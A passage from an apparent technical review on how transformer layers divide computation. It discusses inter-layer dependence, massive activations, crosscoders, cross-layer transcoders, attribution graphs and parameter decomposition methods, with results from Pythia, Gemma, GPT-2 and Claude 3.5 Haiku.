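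A random direction is also a weak control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards various directions and measured how far the state near the end of the model moved. Models largely absorb small disturbances, but in Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and for gender had larger effects than random ones at every angle tested, on most texts. Almost any direction the model uses might therefore do more damage than a random one. As a stricter baseline, they averaged the differences between the model's states on randomly paired texts, which gives a vector with the typical shape of real activations but no particular meaning. A similar control for the connected component would subtract the component computed for a different token, rescaled to the same length.

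Some of the damage may arise because, in many models, a few numbers in the first token's vector become thousands of times larger than usual. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that these *massive activations* lead many attention heads in the middle layers to put most of their weight on the first token, from which they copy almost nothing. When the researchers stopped the first MLP of Llama 3 8B from writing to that token, this pattern disappeared throughout the model. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia has no massive activations at initialisation. It also cites earlier work in which removing these activations could make a model fail, while replacing them with their average values could leave it working.

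Massive activations may explain the large damage from deleting a connected component, and their timing and depth fit this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them emerge in two Pythia models at around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. In Pythia-410M they appear at layer 5, where the three-layer and four-layer windows with the strongest connected components also begin. If neighbouring layers build up the massive activations jointly, deleting their connected component would remove these activations, while deleting a random vector of the same length would leave them mostly intact. The large damage would then reflect one special mechanism at the first token. Repeating the deletion at every position except the first would test this.

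### Similar layers and independent layers

To make a model smaller, engineers often look for neighbouring layers with similar representations, assuming that such layers do little. A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same tokens relative to one another. Kim and Lim found that pairs of layers with higher CKA tended to have smaller connected components in all seven models, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66.

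They then removed blocks of two to four layers, chosen either for a small component or for high CKA. In the Pythia models, the two choices led to perplexities within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 cases. Choosing by CKA worked slightly better, giving the lower perplexity in 12 of the 15. In Amber-7B, however, the block of two chosen by CKA was layers 27 and 28, and removing them raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7. The block chosen for its small component was layers 4 and 5, and removing those raised perplexity only to 23.8.

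The two measures can disagree because similarity compares states that the model actually reaches, while the component compares what a layer writes with what it would have written from another input. A layer may change the state very little, but that small change may depend entirely on its neighbour. A small component also does not make a layer dispensable. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the smallest component of any pair, yet removing them raised perplexity from 30 to 233, so they evidently contribute a lot individually.

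### What a large component can mean

A connected component shows that one layer's write depends on other layers, but not that the layers share a function. The component is large if layer 11 combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" and layer 12 recalls Paris from the result, even though the recall is localised in layer 12. It is also large if the two layers carry out successive steps of the recall.

Redundancy also produces a component. If two layers each add 2 to the stream unless the 2 is already there, running either or both gives $h+2$, so the component is −2. The normalised component has no upper limit, because the second layer writes nothing after the first has run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows a case in GPT-2 small, on the task of repeating the right one of two names. Removing eleven heads together, the usual ones and their backups, cut the right name's lead by 1.30, while the effects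 of removing them one at a time add up to 0.67.

The length of $U_T$ omits the direction of the mismatch, which is also informative. If two layers form a chain, deleting both does as much damage as deleting either one, which is half the sum of the separate damages. If they contribute in parallel, the joint damage equals that sum, and if they back each other up, it exceeds the sum. *Accordion* (2026) reports the ratio of joint damage to summed separate damage for groups of three, six and nine layers, with values ranging from 0.15 to 1.03 depending on which layers are in the group. A low ratio does not prove that the layers form a chain, because it can also occur when one layer corrects another's errors.

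Part of the measured dependence comes from the method. For a window of six layers, the formula combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, and only one uses an input that occurs in the normal model. In the others, some of the earlier layers in the window are skipped, so the last layer may respond erratically. If each version had an independent erratic part a fifth as large as the normal write, these parts alone would produce a normalised component of about $0.2\times\sqrt{32}\approx 1.1$. That could help explain why the values for Pythia-6.9B rise from 0.54 for pairs to 1.40 for windows of six. Kim and Lim acknowledge that skipping layers creates artificial states.

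Normalisation also creates dependence between layers, just as it creates some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found. If an earlier layer makes the stream 25% longer by writing in a direction that a later layer doesn't read, the later layer's write can shrink to 0.8 of its former size. The normalised component is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, although no information has passed between the layers. For comparison, pairs of layers in untrained Pythia models have components of 0.30 to 0.43. Holding the normalisation factor fixed would remove this source of dependence.

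Windows of adjacent layers also miss any dependence between distant layers. Csordás and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 70B by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. This disturbs the later layer's input less than skipping several layers does, because it removes only one vector, but it measures only pairs of layers. Few pairs showed strong dependence, and the layers in those pairs were not always close together.

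The main limitation for studying gating is that each layer counts as one unit. If attention in layer 12 switches on an MLP neuron in the same layer, the whole interaction is inside $g_{12}$ and contributes nothing by itself to the component. Such interactions do occur within layers. In the mixture-of-experts model that *Accordion* studied, removing only the MLP write of layer 8 increased the loss more than removing its attention and MLP writes together. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) skips attention and MLP sublayers separately. The inclusion-exclusion formula could also be applied to separate sublayers, but for three layers this would require 64 runs instead of eight.

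### How layers can average and still depend on one another

Liu and colleagues concluded, partly from measurements on Pythia-410M, that most layers reduce error by averaging. In the same model, Kim and Lim found that skipping the previous layer changes a typical layer's write by 62% of its length. Deleting the two-layer connected component in Pythia-410M multiplied perplexity by 11.8. If the layers were strictly averaging, this deletion should have made no difference, because there would be no connected component to remove. In the main toy model of Peng and colleagues, for example, no layer uses another's output, so all the connected components are exactly zero.

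The weak correlation between neighbouring writes, which helped lead Liu and colleagues to favour averaging, does not measure whether one layer depends on another. If one layer writes a value along one axis, and the next layer reads that value and writes it along a perpendicular axis, the two writes are at right angles even though the second layer would write nothing without the first. Two layers that each add the same fixed vector write in exactly the same direction but are independent.

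The updates are also larger than they look. A 26-degree turn corresponds to a write about 0.45 times as long as the stream. Five such writes at right angles to one another add up to a vector about as long as the stream, so a layer that runs without the five layers before it receives a very different input.

Averaging and dependence can even be parts of the same process. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, analysed residual networks in which $L$ layers, each with $M$ units, start from independent random weights. In the limit of many layers, the state follows a smooth path, where each step depends on the current state. Each layer of a real network supplies a noisy sample of that step. After a fixed number of training steps, the network differs from the ideal by an amount of order

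$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The second term is the noise that remains after averaging over all units in all layers. Its square adds an amount proportional to $1/L$ to the loss, which matches the inverse depth scaling that Liu and colleagues observed. Neighbouring writes can be nearly unrelated because noise dominates each of them. The computation is still serial, because every layer reads a state that earlier layers produced.

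In this theory, each layer contributes only about $1/L$ of the total change, so skipping one should alter the next layer's write by a similarly small fraction, and the connected component should gain another factor of $1/L$ with each further layer in the window. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B allow a rough check, because their residual streams are equally wide but they have 16 and 24 layers. From the shallower model to the deeper one, the component for pairs should fall from 0.69 to about 0.46, but Kim and Lim measured 0.58. For windows of six it should fall from 1.38 to about 0.18, but they measured 1.23. Neighbouring layers in Pythia therefore seem to depend on one another more than noisy samples of a smooth path should, unless the artificial inputs inflate the values for long windows.

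Different parts of a model may also work differently, with early layers computing jointly and later ones averaging. This is consistent with the results for all five Pythia models, where the four-layer window with the strongest component begins at layer 5 or earlier and the weakest window is in the middle or later. Llama shows a similar pattern, since layers in its second half depended little on one another. Peng and colleagues suggest that a few layers may do the essential computation while the others mainly reduce the remaining error. Amber-7B doesn't fit the division between early and later layers, since its strongest four-layer window is layers 27 to 30 of 32.

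Models trained at several depths with everything else equal would help decide between these accounts. Researchers could measure the component twice, once for neighbouring layers and once for neighbouring thirds of the model, with each third treated as a single large layer:

| | Neighbouring layers, as depth doubles | Neighbouring thirds, as depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent averaging | Zero throughout | Zero throughout |
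| Noisy steps along a shared path | Falls by about half | Stays about the same |
| Distinct steps in particular layers | Stays large for some pairs | Stays about the same |

To avoid artificial states, researchers could replace a skipped layer's write with the same layer's write on another text instead of removing it. To study a particular function, such as recalling where the Eiffel Tower is, they would have to measure the effect on the score of "Paris" rather than on the whole vector, because a layer's write serves many functions at once.

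## Features shared across layers: crosscoders and transcoders

Layers serve so many functions partly because language models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, many neurons contribute to each concept's direction, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a *sparse dictionary*, which approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a list of thousands or millions. Each feature has a direction and an activation, which is zero on most tokens.

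The sparse autoencoder, the standard kind of dictionary, reconstructs the same vector it reads. It can show what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model computed it. Transcoders and crosscoders were designed to show more, and each builds in an assumption about depth.

### Three dictionaries

A *transcoder* imitates an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to read an MLP's input $x$ and predict its output:

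$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer, but it has many more hidden units than the original MLP, and a penalty on the activations $z$ keeps most of them at zero. If feature $i$ writes along $d_i$ and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, then at the same position feature $i$ adds $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$ to the pre-activation of feature $j$. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, while $d_i\cdot e_j$ is fixed, like the virtual weights between neurons. Training one transcoder per layer assumes that each layer's computation can be understood on its own. If two layers each compute half of a feature, the feature will appear twice, once in each layer's transcoder.

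A *crosscoder* treats many layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as follows, where $a^l$ is the model's state at layer $l$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b\Big), \qquad a^l \approx W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l.$$

Each crosscoder feature has a single activation for the whole model but its own direction at each layer. This assumes that activity in different layers belongs to one feature if it occurs on the same tokens. In the basic version, a feature can read from later layers than those it writes to, so it does not describe a possible order of computation. In causal variants, a feature reads from one layer and writes either to that layer and later ones or only to later ones.

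The *cross-layer transcoder*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used in *Circuit Tracing*, combines the two ideas. Each feature reads the residual stream $x^l$ at one layer and helps to predict the MLP write $y^k$ at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^l_{\text{enc}}\,x^l), \qquad y^k \approx \sum_{l\le k} W^{l\to k}_{\text{dec}}\,a^l.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Per-layer transcoders are the special case of a cross-layer transcoder in which every feature writes only to its own layer. Using the cross-layer version assumes that part of a later MLP's output can be computed directly from an earlier layer's input.

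Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest one for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. It did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. However, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder performed very similarly in an image model.

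### Carried along or computed in parts

Suppose a dictionary finds the same "Paris" feature at ten layers. One layer may have computed it, after which the residual stream carried it along, or several layers may have contributed to it. Here are three ways in which layers 10 and 11 could produce a feature of strength 6:

| | Layer 10 writes | Layer 11 writes | Layer 11 writes after deletion of layer 10 |
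|---|---|---|---|
| Computed once and carried | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed in parts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Started and then amplified | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The middle row is cross-layer superposition if the neurons involved also serve other features. Lindsey and colleagues consider this natural in a model with more layers than a task has steps, because neighbouring layers can then act almost like one large MLP. The last row is a serial chain. All three rows leave the same feature in the stream after layer 11. A cross-layer transcoder can be used to identify the first row, because it is trained to reconstruct what the MLPs write, and carrying a feature forward requires no write. But its data come only from undisturbed runs, where the second and third rows are identical.

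Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with separate sparse autoencoders for each layer of the 18-layer model's residual stream. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better on a combined measure of accuracy and sparsity. Layers therefore share a lot of structure, but the residual stream carrying features from one layer to the next would be enough to explain this. A feature that persists through ten layers has to be represented ten times across the separate autoencoders but only once in the crosscoder.

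Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weaker in the layers before and after it, often changing gradually. Their directions also drifted considerably, so the residual stream was not just carrying them unchanged. But neither finding establishes that several layers computed them. In a related experiment on the input and output of one MLP, many features seemed to pass through the MLP with only their direction changed. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that gradual growth could come from amplification.

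*fmxcoders* (2026) casts doubt on the crosscoder evidence. In standard crosscoders, a feature's directions have similar lengths at many layers, but its activation depends on only one or two layers on average. The paper proposes a training method that randomly hides layers. Features found this way scored about twice as high on a measure of whether they draw on several layers, although the method rewards features that do.

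Cross-layer transcoders provide somewhat better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features contribute mainly to the outputs of one or a few MLPs, others contribute strongly up to the last layer, and most are in between. This can't be explained by the residual stream passively carrying a feature forward, but it can be explained by later MLPs amplifying the feature. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the outputs of several MLPs vary with the same feature, but weak that those MLPs compute it in parallel.

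### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An *attribution graph* describes how features produce one answer to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They run the prompt and record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation factors.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's features and add an error term for whatever the features miss, so the outputs match the original model exactly.
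3. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which makes every connection between two features linear. Feature $s$ then contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to the pre-activation of feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ sums over all paths through the residual stream and the attention heads.
4. They remove the least influential features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

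For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel routes. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. The routes meet in a feature for sums ending in 95. The function is therefore spread across routes and over successive steps within each route. This broadly agrees with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons of Llama 3 8B, and the graph also shows the connections between them.

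To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the original model. Reversing the features for 6 suppressed the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so such patterns do not always hold.

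The lookup features also clearly show interaction. The feature for 6 and 9 responds to 36 + 59 but not to 36 + 51, 32 + 59 or 32 + 51, so the double difference equals its whole output on 36 + 59.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why a lookup step is necessary. As long as nothing has combined the two numbers, a feature's pre-activation is a sum $p(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$, and therefore

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

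If a feature with a threshold of zero fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

This argument does not apply to the gated neurons in models such as Llama 3, which multiply two readings. Nikankin and colleagues' layer-24 neuron fires for 226 − 68 and 266 − 108 but not for 226 − 108 or 266 − 68. Suppose its gate reads 1, 1, 0 and 2 for these four problems, in that order, and its other direction reads 1, 1, 2 and 0. Both sets of readings satisfy the equation, but the neuron's output is zero only for the last two problems, where it should be off. A gated neuron could therefore combine the numbers in one step, while a transcoder of the kind described here would need two.

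Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including answering a two-hop question. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence of a serial step than reading out the intermediate answer, because changing the intermediate answer changed the final one. However, their examples are successes, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

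### The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

Transcoders have also given new descriptions of the circuit that predicts a war's end year from its start year. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder and looked at the features whose activations varied most across start years. The strongest inputs to these features through the layer-9 head came from features for two-digit numbers. The same was true of the fixed connections, measured without any prompt, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The main features fire for start years in a certain range and raise the scores of later years.

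The researchers then kept only the most variable features or neurons in MLP 10 and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The transcoder therefore gives a more compact account of this MLP, but it can't show how MLPs 8 to 11 share the task, because it covers only one of them.

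In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. It chose features by their influence on one prompt, where the war began in 1711. Some favoured larger numbers. One was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and raised the scores of numbers from roughly 10 to 30, while another responded only to 11. A more surprising feature raised the scores of even numbers after odd start years and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Several influential features barely depended on the start year, unlike the neurons in the original study. Averaging over more prompts might give a cleaner result.

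The feature with the most influence on the score of "18" was in layer 8, but in the original study MLP 8 acted mainly through later MLPs. Both results can hold if the layer-8 feature predicts part of what MLPs 9 to 11 write. The graph would then show the feature's effect on the score as one direct connection, even if the model cannot produce that effect without the later MLPs.

### What fixed attention leaves out

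Attribution graphs can show that information from another token helped to activate a feature, but not why a head read that token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" with the prediction "Sally". It takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so it leaves out how the model found the right name. If context switches a computation on by changing where a head attends, the graph shows the computation but not what switched it on. Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

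Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to the scores behind the attention weights. A score compares the vector at the reading position (the query) with the vector at a position it could read (the key). If these vectors are sums of features, $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

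leaving out error and bias terms. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each term is zero unless both features are active, so every pair with a nonzero weight interacts, as the two readings of a SwiGLU neuron do. Listing the largest terms shows which features made the head attend where it did.

The method also has to identify which attention heads carried the information. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer and each head's share of it is easy to calculate. But connections through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

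In the Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys of between 3 and 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted other aunts' names. Removing them from fewer than half as many heads was enough when the researchers kept attention in the remaining heads fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, which would be redundancy between layers.

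In an example closer to a switch, the model completes the French sentence for "The opposite of 'small' is", and certain heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". These heads attend to "small" partly because a feature for "opposite" is active at the query position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature in the queries, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead. The word "opposite" therefore helps determine whether these heads pass on their result.

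Attention scores can also perform computations that one might expect of an MLP. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. An experiment that held attention fixed would not have detected this comparison.

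These results show how features can control what attention brings to a position, but not which MLP neurons respond, so they explain only half of the gating. The list of pairs also explains each attention score separately, although the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others, and the researchers still have to look by hand for features that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

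### Attention features spread over heads

Single attention heads, like neurons, may be the wrong units of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a *multi-token transcoder*, where each feature reads at one position and writes at another. A fixed mix of the layer's heads determines how the feature moves between them. When they allowed each feature only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. This is moderate evidence that a single attention function is often spread over several heads within a layer.

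Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention features that span layers by training sparse autoencoders on the value vectors, which carry the information that heads move, in layers 4 and 10. A joint dictionary needed about half as many active features as two separate ones combined, which they regard as significant evidence for such features. But both layers read the same residual stream, so if every feature in it persisted from layer 4 to layer 10, the separate dictionaries would count each one twice and a joint dictionary would also need half as many. The choice of layers also favoured this result, because these two contained the clearest heads for repeating earlier text.

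### Collapsed steps

Cross-layer transcoders are attractive because they shorten the paths in a graph of the model's computation, but this can misrepresent how the model works. The average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. This simplification is useful if the model was only amplifying "Copenhagen". However, the per-layer features also included a Denmark feature that reinforced the Copenhagen features and was reinforced by them, and this interaction was missing from the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is wrong about the mechanism if the original model relies on such interactions.

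*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrates the problem in a model with a known mechanism. The model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and checks whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. Its first layer has four neurons, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, that detect the differences. The second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is nonzero only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output exactly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output, whereas per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

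The training penalty favors extending an active feature to later layers over activating new features there. It depends on the length of all a feature's write directions joined into one vector, so four directions of length 1 are penalized only as much as one of length 2. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but it was spread about evenly across layers in per-layer graphs.

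An earlier version of the paper, posted on LessWrong, describes how this can change an explanation. Gemma completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT software licence, with "sell". Per-layer transcoders found features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text.

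One reader of the post suggested that the licence example shows only that this transcoder missed a feature. Another wanted to see the toy model and its replacement give different answers on new inputs, since the transcoder had matched the toy model on all 16 possible inputs. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can give the same outputs on every input and still work differently inside. A third reader had changed the penalty for a transcoder on Qwen 3 so that each write direction was penalized by its full length. Active features were spread over the layers much as before, which suggests that low penalties on write directions are not the whole explanation.

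Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard either. The researchers concede that in Gemma the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer features an artefact. A toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that even a per-layer transcoder can depart from the mechanism it imitates, for example when a single layer computes absolute values. Where both tools find a chain of steps, the number of steps in the model may well lie between their two counts, because cross-layer transcoders tend to merge steps and per-layer transcoders tend to list the same feature repeatedly.

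Intervening on features gives only limited evidence about depth. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over further layers. Their usual procedure also holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Changes in the model's final answer are better evidence, but they do not show how many layers lie between a feature and the answer.

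The LessWrong post proposes a more direct test: stopping a later layer from reading what an earlier layer wrote for a particular feature, while leaving both layers in place. The feature should survive if each layer computes part of it, but fail if the later layer needs the earlier result. This amounts to deleting a connected component for one feature instead of for the whole write. The researchers ran the test on the toy model, where it broke the computation, but did not run it on Gemma.

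## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a new network, which may compute the same output in a different way. Parameter decomposition avoids this by keeping the original network and splitting its weights into parts. A part can span several layers, so in principle the method can find a mechanism without assuming how many layers it occupies.

### Weights as a sum of parts

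All of a model's weights together form one long list of numbers, $\theta$. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for lists of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Each $P_c$ is a parameter component. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single component could still contain all the weights involved and be zero everywhere else. Removing that component should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

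Infinitely many sets of components add up to $\theta$, and most don't correspond to mechanisms in the model. Braun and colleagues therefore look for a set in which the model needs as few components as possible on any given input, and each component is simple, with low-rank matrices in few layers.

Components can meet these conditions and still have nothing to do with how the model works. Someone could train a hundred specialist networks, one for each kind of text, and add a last component equal to $\theta$ minus their sum. Each text would then need only one component. To rule this out, the unneeded components must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. This construction fails that test because removing only the last component leaves all hundred specialists running at once.

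Checking every combination of components is impossible, so Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the few with the largest effects and adjusts them until they reproduce the original output. Penalties keep the sum of all the components close to $\theta$ and the rank of each component low.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

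Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they could work out what the components should be. In one test, the input is a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, nearly all of them zero, and the network has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each number $x_i$. The residual stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLPs only have to supply the ReLU part. But the two MLPs have 25 neurons each, so 50 neurons have to compute 100 functions.

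With one neuron per function, the network could compute only half of the functions. In the trained network, neurons in both layers instead served several functions each, which is cross-layer superposition on a small scale. The researchers identified which neurons served which function by multiplying how strongly each neuron reads $x_i$ by how strongly it affects the $i$-th output.

APD recovered most of this structure. Its components used neurons in both MLPs, and plots of their contributions closely matched those of the original network. When the researchers removed half of the components at random, the error usually stayed small if the components for the active inputs remained, but rose sharply if those were removed.

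More components handled two functions at once than in a network with all 50 neurons in one layer, and some functions needed several components. Both problems almost disappeared when the researchers limited each component to rank one in each layer.

This is good evidence that the method can find a mechanism that spans two layers. It doesn't show how the layers divide the computation, because a component shows which weights belong together, not whether one layer depends on the other's output. A ReLU takes only one step, so the two MLPs probably contribute in parallel, but the second also receives the first's output and might be correcting it.

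Braun and colleagues also tested APD on gating, using a two-layer network they built by hand to compute four functions of a number, each switched on by its own control input. APD roughly separated the four functions but put some of the weights in the wrong component. The published example was the best of many runs, and small changes to the settings often made training fail.

### Subcomponents and causal importance

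An APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, which rules the method out for large models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent mechanisms in superposition.

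The method, SPD, also replaces gradient estimates with a direct test. Small extra networks predict the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input, a number from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact. One with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between intact and absent, and the output should stay the same regardless. A penalty on $g_c$ pushes the importances down as far as the output allows. SPD recovered the mechanisms of the two-MLP network and of a deeper version that APD could hardly handle.

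This gain comes with a drawback for studying depth, because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix. A mechanism that spans layers now comes out as several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group. In the toy networks, they already knew the right groups.

### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. They found that random removal is too easy a test, because with thousands of subcomponents the most harmful combinations are so rare that random sampling hardly ever finds them. Their version, VPD (the V stands for "adversarial"), adds an optimiser that searches for the values of $r_c$ that damage the output most. When they trained without this *adversarial ablation*, the optimiser could make the decomposition's predictions worse than random ones.

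The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, numbered 0 to 3, each with six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents in active use, of which 205 had some causal importance at an average token. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The selected subcomponents therefore miss a good deal of what the model learned later.

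The evidence is mixed on whether the subcomponents reflect real divisions in the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. If the method were dividing the weights arbitrarily, one would expect it to use more subcomponents when more were available. But repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gave rather different subcomponents, whose average similarity to the closest match in another run was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 before training. The researchers think there may be many equally good decompositions. If so, a claim that a particular subcomponent carries out a function is partly a claim about the run that produced it.

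### One function, several heads

VPD can also split attention matrices, which hold the weights of all the heads in a layer. Head 1 of layer 1 mostly attends to the previous token, and several other heads also attend to it substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that have weights in several of these heads and together raise attention to nearby tokens. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent changed little.

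Whether this function counts as localised depends on the unit. Counted in heads it is distributed, but counted in subcomponents much of it depends on a single pair, and counted in layers it is in one place. (Heads in other layers may do the same job, which this experiment didn't examine.)

Another query subcomponent in the same layer shows interaction within attention. It responds to most forms of "to be" but usually matters only when the verb follows words like "it" or "there", as in "there is". A query affects attention only where it meets a matching key, and the two key subcomponents that this subcomponent pairs with most strongly respond to those preceding words.

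### Six subcomponents or 150

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still produce this word, and found six. They form two paths:

- A layer 0 MLP reads "princess" and writes information associated with women. Layer 3 attention then carries this to the position of "lost". Two subcomponents do the first step and two the second.
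- Two subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns.

The first path is a serial chain, and the second adds to the result in parallel. With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also worked for "The lady lost", a prompt not used in the search.

This apparently complete explanation fails under adversarial ablation. When an optimiser could choose which of the other subcomponents to leave in, and how strongly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The researchers then searched for a set that could withstand this interference and found one of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443, below the model's own 0.586.

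| | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
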